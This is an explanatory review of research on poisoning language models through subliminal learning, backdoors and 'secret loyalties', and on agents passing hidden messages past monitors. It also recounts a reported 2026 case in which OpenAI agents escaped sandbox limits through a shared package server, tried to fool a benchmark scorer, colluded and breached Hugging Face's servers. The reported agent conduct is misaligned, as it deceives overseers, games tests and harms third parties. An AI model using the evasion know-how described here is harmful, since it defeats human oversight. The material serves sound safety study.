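A developer might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it and checking whether the model misbehaves. Clarke and colleagues found that this test can miss poisoned data. In their experiments, poisoned examples that had little or no effect on their own produced a backdoor when mixed with clean examples of the same kind of task.

In the main experiment, a teacher that answered only in German wrote number lists for prompts containing a trigger. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the trigger was present and never if it was absent. Extra training time doesn't explain the difference, because a student trained for as long on the teacher's 5,000 lists alone never answered in German.

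| Behaviour when the trigger was present | Poisoned data only | Clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3-8B adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-8B gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Image classifier mistakes other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The likely explanation is that clean data removes an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the data doesn't show which of them goes with the trait. Clarke and colleagues think the student mostly associates the trait with the task, which rarely comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples show the same task without the trait, which makes the trigger a better predictor of the trait. The persona and image experiments involved no teacher with a hidden trait, so the effect doesn't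 depend on subliminal learning.

The trigger in this experiment was an inoculation prompt, which Anthropic's researchers had used to keep reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. After training on cheating examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to that prompt 6.7% of the time, slightly more than the 4.3% for an untrained model. When the training data also contained honest examples under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, while behaviour under the normal prompt stayed about the same. A developer who uses inoculation prompting might therefore see good results in everyday use and miss the misalignment that the inoculation prompt triggers.

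Clarke and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen by accident when a developer distils several specialised teacher models into one student. If the programming teacher alone had a bad trait, the other teachers' data would supply the contrast, and the student might show the trait only when programming. They haven't tested this. Apart from the image classifier, they fine-tuned two small language models and did not examine training from scratch.

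### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne say a model has a "secret loyalty" if it pursues an attacker's interests on its own initiative in many situations. Unlike a model with a simple backdoor, it would need no trigger and could decide for itself when and how to help the attacker.

A coding model would be an attractive target because it writes software for so many organisations. An attacker who compromises a popular one can plant flaws in everything it writes, including other AI systems. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario of a poisoned coding agent, the developer discovers the problem nine months after release. By then nobody can tell the sound code from the compromised code, and companies have to rewrite years of work.

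Parts of this are already possible. Syros and colleagues showed that coding agents can carry reliable backdoors, and a simple experiment shows how selective the harm could be. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that a researcher at AISLE, which sells security software, trained five open-weight models to repair faults correctly in ordinary projects. On code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, the models made the same repairs but also inserted a harmless extra line. They recognised the project from its code, so an inspector would have had no secret phrase to search for. Lamerton and Roger (2026) have also trained models with narrow loyalties that appear only in very specific conversations.

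The more alarming version, in which a model schemes for an attacker without a trigger, is still conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne say current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, though they think models may develop these abilities soon. No one has publicly shown that an outsider could poison a leading company's coding model in this way without being caught.

Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, alongside governments, company insiders and terrorist groups. An agent that prepares training data for its successor would already have the access that an outsider has to steal. Balcells Obeso and colleagues have shown that a model can write data for such an attack when told to. The attack would also require the model to write the data without being told to, and the data's effects to last through the rest of the successor's training,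 neither of which their experiment tested.

### Defences

Filtering works best when the harmful examples look harmful. In the number experiments, the filters left only digits and separators, so a stricter filter would have had nothing to find. Clarke and colleagues cite other work that found content filtering alone unreliable against subliminal transfer. Their own results indicate that the danger may come from how examples combine, while filters usually check examples one at a time. A developer can partly address this by testing suspicious data together with the clean data it will be mixed with.

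Changing the text can destroy a hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers did this. Shuffling would ruin a program, so only paraphrasing is practical for most data. But Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning through datasets of paraphrases, so a developer would probably need a model without the trait to do the paraphrasing.

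Mixing in data from a teacher without the trait can also help. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which transfer nearly stopped when a quarter of the data came from such a teacher. In their own work, clean data could make poisoned data more effective, but this depended on a feature that marked the poisoned examples. When they removed that feature in the German experiment, the trait disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Dilution is therefore a risky defence if a template, topic or other feature of the text shows which examples came from the bad source.

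Using a student with a different base model from the teacher blocks many subliminal transfers. Blank and colleagues looked for the reason in Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated open models. Shifting a model's activations towards a trait reliably helped it predict what a copy of itself with that trait would write, but helped it less in predicting the other model's output. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* detected no transfer when the judge and student had different base models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites research in which traits did pass between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. A different base model also does little against ordinary poisoning, in which the harmful lesson is in the text's content.

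A developer can choose an unrelated teacher only if it knows which model wrote its data. That is easy to know for data the developer generates itself, but much harder for text from the public web, where a model's output may carry no label. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data went into a model and where it came from. None of these studies tested whether such records would have prevented an attack, but the records would help investigators trace the poisoned data afterward and identify other models trained on it.

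Developers would also have to keep those records separate from the training text. If every answer carried a tag naming the model that wrote it, a model trained on those answers could learn to associate a bad trait with the tag. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags before mixing data, but they haven't tested this either.

If screening fails, a developer can still examine the trained student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the effect beyond text-only models, identified hidden traits from the changes that fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without access to the training data. The method compares the student with its base model, so it could help a company that fine-tunes a model it already trusts. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger may have no trustworthy base for the comparison.

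## Hidden messages in ordinary text and code

A model can also pass information to another model through wording alone, without training it or giving it an instruction. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) had one GPT-5.6 agent write routine updates about a security incident while keeping one fact confidential. After 60 rounds, a second agent could work out that fact from the wording almost every time. A third model checked each update for leaks and approved all the final ones.

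### What a hidden message needs

A sender can hide a message only if it can choose between several acceptable wordings. If the billing agent could describe its repair in any of four accurate sentences, its choice could carry two bits of information, since each bit doubles the number of possible messages the reader can tell apart.

The intended reader must also know what each choice stands for, and anyone checking the text must not. Encryption can keep a message from an observer, but the observer can tell from the scrambled text that there is a secret, while a note with a hidden message still looks like a note about a billing repair.

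Two agents in separate sessions will find it hard to read a hidden message the same way, because they have had no chance to agree on how to read it. Copies of the same model find this easier. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and a copy of it to choose a scheme for hiding messages without consulting each other. They chose the same one about 56% of the time when the scheme was simple and about 16% when it was complex.

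A hidden message can be as short as one bit, which may be all a coding agent needs to tell a colluding reviewing agent whether to let a change through. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) assumes that agents could rig an auction or a round of peer review by sending one to three bits at a time.

### Measuring secrecy

The standard version of the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 described two prisoners planning an escape in messages that a warden reads. Even if the warden could not decode the hidden content, knowing that it was there would be very useful.

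Christian Cachin measures secrecy by comparing each possible text's probability in ordinary writing (P) with its probability in writing that carries hidden messages (Q). His measure is the relative entropy, the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible texts. When these probabilities are the same for every text, the relative entropy is zero, and no test of the text can beat guessing. Ghanem derives from this measure that the share of hidden messages a test catches can't exceed its false-alarm rate plus the square root of half the relative entropy.

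Suppose a writer has two interchangeable wordings and ordinarily uses each half the time, but uses the first 60% of the time when hiding messages. The relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. Half of that is 0.01, and the square root of 0.01 is 0.1. A warden who accepts false alarms on 1% of innocent texts can therefore catch at most about 11% of texts with hidden messages when judging from a single text. If the sender's secrets call for each wording half the time, the relative entropy is zero and the warden cannot detect the messages from the text.

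To use this measure, the warden has to know what ordinary writing looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this is circular for a model's written reasoning, because nobody can collect a sample of innocent reasoning without first knowing which reasoning is innocent. Odd wording isn't a reliable sign of a hidden message either, because training can leave a model with strange habits of expression that mean nothing, and text that contains a hidden message can read normally.

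Anwar and colleagues instead measure how much a text helps its readers perform a task. They give the same text to the suspected recipient and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the secret code, then compare how much each one improves. The difference between the two improvements is the "steganographic gap". Dividing this gap by the recipient's improvement gives the fraction of the benefit that only the recipient can get.

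They tested this on a puzzle about coin flips, using models they had trained to reason in private code words. Reading the reasoning raised the trained model's accuracy by 52 percentage points and that of a second model, which knew only some of the code words, by 37 points. The second model therefore did not get 1 − 37/52, or about 29%, of the trained model's gain. For a comparison model that knew none of the code words, the fraction was 92%. They found no positive gap for text that hinted at a secret through its tone, which any capable model could pick up.

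This method can work even if the text is statistically perfect, but the auditor has to be able to replay the text to both models and judge their responses safely, and the hidden content has to affect a task the auditor thought to test. In one experiment, the same disguised reasoning produced almost no gap between the two models on solving maths problems, but a large one on whether the model had said it was being evaluated. A message that mattered only months later would produce no gap. The result also depends on the comparison model. Giving that model more time to think narrowed the gap, and models related to the sender seemed better at decoding the text than a newer model.

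Anwar and colleagues simulated the hidden reasoning because they considered current models' own abilities too weak. In their tests, one model was in effect writing to itself, but they say the method extends easily to separate agents.

Anwar and colleagues found only one leading developer, Anthropic, that reports tests for encoded reasoning. Anthropic uses a different comparison, training one copy of the base model on a model's original reasoning and another on paraphrases of it, then checking whether the first does better. Anwar and colleagues think either result is hard to interpret. The first copy may do no better because a code survived paraphrasing, or it may do better only because the paraphraser dropped a useful step of honest reasoning.

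### The evidence up to 2025

Roger and Greenblatt, in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), showed in a simple setting that training could teach a model to encode its reasoning. They warned that the same skill would let separate copies of a model communicate in secret. They described the schemes and defences they studied as quite simple.

The next year, Motwani and colleagues had agents try to coordinate through hidden messages while an overseer read everything. GPT-4 agents succeeded about 26% of the time. In a separate case study, GPT-4 had confidential information about a company and refused to base investment advice on it. But when GPT-4 and the user both knew something it thought the overseer didn't, it passed the information on in disguise, against its instructions. Motwani and colleagues thought monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain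 the risk, because the models of the time couldn't use the more advanced techniques. They expected that to change and recommended continuous testing.

Mathew and colleagues' *Hidden in Plain Text*, first released in 2024, studied how such collusion might arise. By Ghanem's account, they showed that a badly specified reward could lead agents to coordinate secretly, and that this coordination could survive paraphrasing. According to Dineen and colleagues, the coordination depended on an outside process, either training that changed the models' weights or a separate learner model that kept rewriting the agents' instructions.

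Other researchers asked models directly to hide messages. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* reports that commercial models reached up to 65% accuracy with 24-bit messages. Open models reached up to 60% after training, but with only 4-bit messages. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski and colleagues tested leading models with and without a supplied scheme. Anwar and colleagues read the results as evidence of an early ability, with models able to reason in simple codes on request but doing worse as the work became more complex.

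These scores may understate what the senders could do. Most such tests count a success only when a second model recovers the message, so a failure could come from either the sender or the reader. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, separated the two by collecting 7,200 responses from three small commercial models told to hide a message, and using a program to check whether the message was there. In 168 responses, the message was there but the reading model had missed it.

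Recovery of the hidden messages depended heavily on which model read the text. Tailor and colleagues gave the same 158 texts to all three models. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written nearly all of those texts, which may have helped it. If a company's AI reviewer finds nothing in a file, another model may still be able to read a message there.

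The program also found 706 responses in which the sender hid the message in a pattern the instructions hadn't specified, 675 of them from Gemini. The original version of the program missed these patterns, and Tailor and colleagues had to extend it after looking at the texts. A monitor that checks only for known schemes would also miss new ones.

Success scores can also overstate how well a model reads hidden messages. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini returned the old message in 44 of 58 cases and the new one in four. It may have been partly predicting a likely word instead of reading the characters that were there.

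### A code that agents worked out for themselves

In all of these studies, somebody told the agents to hide a message, gave them a scheme or adjusted them between attempts. Dineen and colleagues tested agents without that help. The agents started with no code or shared history, and their weights and instructions stayed fixed throughout.

In the first experiment, the sender saw one of four secret values and picked one of four prewritten summaries of an inspection report. The receiver saw the summary and guessed the value. Both then learned only whether the guess was right. The instructions told the sender to keep the value confidential and told both agents to maximise the team's score, but didn't explain how the score was calculated. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents got 95% of new cases right, compared with 25% by chance. Six of the nine pairings of models beat chance.

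Feedback accounted for much of the improvement in accuracy. Dineen and colleagues copied a set of Sol games after eight rounds, when accuracy averaged 54%, and ran each copy for another 16 rounds. Accuracy reached 87.5% in the copies that kept getting feedback, compared with 58% in those that got no further feedback.

The second experiment was closer to real work. The sender belonged to a security company and knew which of four network connections was malicious. It was instructed to keep that confidential and to summarise a public report, in its own words, for a customer's agent. The customer's agent then chose one connection to block, and the team scored if it blocked the malicious one. A monitor running Sol saw the report and the proposed summary, but not the earlier rounds. It was instructed to reject any unsupported claim, disclosure or coded message. This time the sender also saw which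 connection the customer's agent had blocked, so it got somewhat more than one bit of feedback.

Each of five models played ten 60-round games as the sender, always with Sol as the receiver. Every game ended with 16 test cases.

| Sender | Final accuracy | With a standard reply instead | Receiver without its history | Updates approved and delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 27.5% | 26.2% | 100% |
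| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 20.6% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 21.2% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 25.6% | 30.6% | 10% |

Sonnet's 3.8% is below chance because a rejected update counted as a wrong answer, and nearly all of its final updates failed the checks. Most of Luna's updates passed the checks but gave the receiver no information. The Opus average obscures differences between games, since only three of the ten showed clear communication. In one of those three, the receiver still got 13 of 16 cases right without its history, so a newcomer could read the code.

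The two middle columns are controls. When Dineen and colleagues replaced the sender's update with the same standard reply every time, the receiver's accuracy fell to about chance, so it wasn't getting the answer from the public report or from habit. Accuracy also fell to about chance when they kept the real updates but wiped the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, so the receiver needed both the sender's wording and the experience of earlier rounds to interpret it.

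A third control tested whether the wording determined the receiver's decision. Dineen and colleagues took updates that Sol had written about one connection and put them into cases where a different connection was malicious. In all 160 tests, the receiver blocked the connection that the update had been written for.

Most of the updates were also accurate. Dineen and colleagues checked all 320 final updates from Sol and Terra. Four contained a recognisable code for the answer, and about 90 went slightly beyond what the report supported. For the other 228, the receiver got the answer right 220 times with its history and 63 times without it. A monitor that checks whether each statement is true would have no reason to reject any of those 228.

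The gap is almost as large as it could be on Anwar and colleagues' measure. Compared with the standard reply, Sol's updates raised accuracy by about 71 points for the receiver that had played the earlier rounds. A receiver with no history scored only about one point above chance with the same updates, so about 98% of the benefit was available only to the experienced receiver.

### How much information got through

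Sol's pairs communicated about 1.88 bits per message, assuming their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers. The maximum was 2 bits, because there were four equally likely secrets. The pairs got 158 of 160 final cases right, an error rate e of 1.25%. The bits per message are 2 − H(e) − e × log₂3, where H(e) = −e × log₂e − (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. H(e) is 0.097 and the last term is 0.020. The result would be slightly higher if the errors favoured a particular wrong answer.

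At that rate, a 128-bit secret key would take at least 68 messages, while a signal to approve one bad change would fit in a single message. But nobody has shown that these agents could send a key that long. They learned to distinguish the same four possibilities each time.

Related tests suggest that larger sets of messages are much harder to learn. In these tests, the agents were allowed to signal, and a fixed sender used a mapping that the receiver didn't expect. With 16 sentences, the receiver's accuracy rose from 3% to 69% over 24 rounds. With 64 sentences, it reached only 3%, partly because most of the sentences never came up during play.

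But when Sol already found the mapping natural, the receiver got more than 90% right before the first round, even with 64 sentences. This fits what Motwani and colleagues saw with GPT-4 and its copy. It is more worrying than the learning result, because agents that share expectations from training need little or no practice together. It worked only for some kinds of sentence, though. With four bland sentences about an inspection, the receiver started out no better than chance, even when the mapping was the one Sol favoured.

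### What the result depends on

The agents' team scored only when the secret got through, even though the sender was told to keep it confidential. Nobody told the agents to build a code, but the scoring rewarded every leak, so the experiment falls somewhere between a test of capability and a test of propensity. Agents that gain nothing from sharing a secret might never develop such a channel.

The conflict is plausible, though. Agents from two companies, such as a security provider and its customer, might share a goal but be allowed to exchange only some of the information that would help them reach it.

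The scores also don't establish that the sender meant to signal. A model that knows which connection is malicious may phrase things a little differently each time without any plan, and a good enough reader can learn the pattern. The first experiment offers some evidence for this. Dineen and colleagues used each game's final messages to work out which sentence stood for which value, then applied that key to messages from round four. The key decoded them more accurately than the receiver had at the time, by about 10 percentage points, so the messages were already leaking the secret before the receiver knew how to read them. Unintended leakage is closer to contamination than to collusion, but it still reveals the confidential fact.

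Small changes in the set-up seem to affect the results a great deal. A working channel developed in all seven games of an earlier version where the sender had permission to signal, but in only two of twenty games of an earlier confidential version. Dineen and colleagues then designed the incident task that produced the 98.8%. Because the report, the monitor and the feedback all differed between versions, it isn't clear which change caused the different results.

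The game also gave the agents conditions that many real jobs lack: the same partner for 60 rounds, the same four possibilities, an unchanging public report and prompt, and reliable feedback. Once the receiver had learned the code, it still got 95.6% right with only the last eight rounds of history.

### Rewriting the messages

One defence is to have another model paraphrase every message, which destroys any hidden meaning carried by the exact words. Motwani and colleagues proved that paraphrasing can't remove every hidden message. A paraphrase has to keep the content, and the sender can often hide information in the choice of content, such as which true fact to mention. A paraphraser that also changed the content would risk damaging the work.

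Dineen and colleagues tried it on the final updates from the ten Sol games. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above chance. The information per message fell much more steeply, from about 1.9 bits to at least 0.14 if the errors are evenly spread.

They then ran three new games with the paraphraser in place from the first round. The agents learned more slowly and finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while matching games without paraphrasing all reached 100%. These scores correspond to roughly 0.8 to 1.3 bits per message. The receiver never saw the sender's wording in these games, so it must have learned to read whatever differences survived the rewriting. Three games are too few to say how often this would happen, but they show that a test on an established code can overstate how well a paraphraser works.

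The paraphraser also introduced errors into the updates. In 45 of 160 rewrites of the final updates, it described logs as under review when they were only available or awaiting review. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 160 rewrites started from an accurate update and kept its facts. On those, the receiver's correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so new wording alone does disrupt the code. But in the other rewrites, some of the protection may have come from factual errors, which a security company's customers would not want.

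To limit such damage, a company might paraphrase only the messages that a detector finds suspicious. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this in *StegoGuard-LM* with 104 texts that carried hidden messages through scripted word choices. Rewriting every text blocked the full message in 103 cases. Rewriting only the texts flagged by a detector set to raise few false alarms blocked it in one case. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but altered 35 of 104 innocent texts.

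So the weak point was the detector, not the rewriting. Dimgba and Williams also let a simulated attacker switch between hiding methods after a failure. The attacker recovered more bits by switching, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It could choose only from a fixed list of methods, so it was much less inventive than the agents in Dineen and colleagues' games.

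### Detection across many messages

StegoGuard-LM judges each text on its own, which makes faint signals hard to catch. In the earlier example, where hiding messages raised the use of one wording from 50% to 60%, a single text gave the warden almost no evidence. A warden who counted that wording across 100 independent texts could catch the sender about 38% of the time, with about 1% false alarms. With 400 texts, the detection rate would rise to about 95%. The warden would need to know which wordings to count and how often an innocent writer uses them.

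Ghanem proposes a detector for agents from different companies that share infrastructure when no company can inspect another's models. It would combine evidence from many rounds, including wording, timing, the pattern of tool calls and whether agents' messages predict outcomes that they shouldn't. An adversary that knows the design would keep changing its code to evade detection, and the detector would have to keep its false alarm rate to 1% or 0.1%.

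Nobody knows yet how well this kind of detection works. Ghanem's paper, submitted in August 2026, labels the numbers in its results tables as "illustrative placeholders", so it has no measured error rates. It does establish a limit on what any detector can catch if it sees only the agents' behaviour. A slow enough channel can escape such a detector, and the limit is lower still if the monitor sees only some of the messages. Ghanem also expects that agents could evade current methods by spreading a message over several sessions, because those methods start afresh with each session.

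An organisation that runs the sending agent is better placed than Ghanem's outside monitor to detect hidden messages, because it knows the secret. It can check whether the wording of past messages varies with the secret, even if each message looks ordinary and the overall mix of wordings is normal. In games where Claude Sonnet 5 sent ready-made summaries to Sol, Dineen and colleagues built a simple decoder that, for each sentence, chose the guess that had most often been right before. It decoded 61% of the final messages, compared with 65% for Sol. The monitor in the incident games failed partly because it saw each message without this history.

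That kind of check is easy when there are only four sentences. With free-form updates, the monitor would have to choose which of countless small differences to count, and if it tried enough of them, some would match the secret by chance. It would need to confirm any pattern it found on a separate set of messages.

### Code, comments and commit messages

None of these studies measured hidden messages between agents in code, comments or commit messages (the short notes that describe each set of changes). Ghanem designed a test in which colluding agents from different companies review one another's code and signal through comments or tool calls, but has not reported running it. Of the three planned settings, Ghanem expects this one to be the hardest for a detector because agents can vary their behavior in so many ways.

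Anwar and colleagues came closest to testing whether a finished program can carry a hidden message. They trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in code while solving a programming problem and planting a backdoor in the solution. They tested which models could recover the backdoor's trigger from the reasoning, and the trained model's advantage grew with the amount of training. But the secret was in the reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether the finished program could carry it.

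A commit message is probably the nearest thing in software to the updates in the incident game. It is a short summary of facts that anyone can check, and the author can word it in many ways. Code also gives an author choices, such as variable names, but it has to run. Many projects also reformat code automatically, which would erase any signal in the layout. Paraphrasing a program is riskier than paraphrasing an update, because a small change in meaning can break the program.

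The other conditions from the game are less common in a software project. A coding agent often doesn't know which agent will read its work, and it may never learn what that agent did with it. It may also start each session with no memory of the last. The repository's record of past changes and reviews could serve as its memory, but a monitor can read that record too.

Agents may also have little reason to hide their messages if nobody is reading them closely. The OpenAI agents that coordinated through a shared package server in 2026 used a message board that anyone with access could read.

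## Agents coordinating through a shared package server: the 2026 OpenAI case

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone joined in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. They had found one another through a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. Nobody had told them to cooperate or to attack Hugging Face.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the first signs of trouble in the spring to the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, concentrates on the week of the intrusion. In September, OpenAI still called the incident the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party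 impact from misaligned models*.

### One server for many agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet.

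The agents still needed to install ordinary software. OpenAI let them do this through Artifactory, a program that fetches software packages from the internet and stores copies, so the agents never had to contact outside sites themselves. The agents all shared one installation of Artifactory, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore see traces of what other agents had installed, even before any of them tried to communicate.

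About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### From a stray file to a message board

OpenAI traces the coordination to training runs in the spring. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, failed, and happened to leave a file on the server. The timeline in OpenAI's report lists an earlier file, from 20 April.

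On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It doubted that this would work, according to the reasoning quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the next day, other agents exploring the server began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write files, so they didn't need to break in. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

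An earlier account makes the start look more deliberate. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* says the first agent to write to the server left a note telling others what it had discovered. The article is based on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference. The later technical report describes that first file as incidental and the note of 12 May as the first message.

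OpenAI saw agents start communicating by accident in other training runs too. An agent would write something to a shared system as a reminder to itself, or to test the system. A second agent would find it, infer that other agents were present and start using the system to reach them.

### The June alert and the July repair

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this well before the intrusion. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before the alert, but OpenAI's report mentions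 evidence of this only from a second investigation in July.

That investigation began after the agents' heavy use of the server caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared login, blocked the routes it knew the agents had exploited, and had a new installation running by 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' messages. They handled the repair as a security problem, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to Axios, the company believed it had fixed the problem.

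Some people at OpenAI had identified the message board, but those deciding whether it was safe to resume did not know about it. OpenAI says that this kind of agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. For example, a security engineer might see a note asking for a missing file as harmless clutter, while an alignment researcher might see it as a sign that separate agents are starting to work together.

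### The new board

By the afternoon of 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages on the rebuilt server. That evening, another agent started what became the main board. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same server, so it asked them for help by writing the request as a folder's name. Agents had previously written notes in files. Writing messages as folder names needed only the basic permissions for installing packages, so the repair hadn't prevented it.

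Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board.

The agents often discussed how to cheat. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), they had a method for producing the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version didn't include it, and they could have passed by submitting their flags.

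The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day, agents found a way into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

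The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. OpenAI connected the breach to its agents on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

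Both reports say that the agents wanted a passing score, but they emphasise different motives. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The researchers didn't check these labels closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

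### How the agents organised their work

The agents mostly posted questions and requests at first, then more ideas, results and files later. Because the board limited the length of each entry, the agents developed conventions for splitting files into pieces, and many wrote programs to send and reassemble the pieces. A new agent could download tools and notes from the board and continue where others had stopped.

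The agent that founded the main board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent became the main coordinator. It sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Other conventions spread more slowly. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox, a folder where other agents could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently on its own, because the main list of messages had become too long to handle. The next day, a third agent looked inside an existing mailbox and copied the design. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

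| Convention | Messages or files, 6–13 July |
|---|---|
| Messages addressed to a particular agent | 24,778 |
| Messages that used mailboxes | 19,504 |
| Shared files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and holds | 3,810 |
| Signed messages | 429 |

Wijk and colleagues counted these messages by searching for patterns in the text. Some messages fall into more than one row, and the first count is probably well below the true number.

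Agents posted a "hold" to ask others to stop work on something, and a "veto" to block a proposal. In one case, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy, but the team allowed only one agent to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

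The system also failed often. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered. Some agents ignored holds or overwrote each other's work. A veto did work in one exchange between two agents using a computer that agents had already hacked. One planned to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the plan when the other objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system.

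Approval from another agent could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's servers because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no more authority over Hugging Face than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

The agents eventually began to question whether messages were genuine, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action. Some agents then began to add digital signatures to important messages. The writer signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and readers check the signature with a linked public key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys.

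Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not that the key holder had given its real name when it first posted the key or had any right to give orders. Some agents also didn't verify signatures. One considered whether to verify a signature, ran the script without doing so, and then reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation.

Agents also tried to alter shared software and the records of their own actions, and partly succeeded. The altered records that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests.

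### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. For example, scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer, so an agent that helped the others study the scorer had nothing to gain and might spoil its own result. Several agents did it anyway, and one called this altruistic in its reasoning.

Others needed persuading. The main coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. One reluctant agent got a message saying that its experiment would save hundreds of others and asking it to honour its commitment. Another agreed to a test that might crash it and promised to report back, but it never posted again, and its record ends right after the test. Other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

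Agents that made these sacrifices often gave up less than it seems. Many volunteers were almost out of budget, or thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag in a way the scorer would penalize. One agent with a very large budget left decided its own prospects were perhaps already close to zero. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out when its own turn came, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

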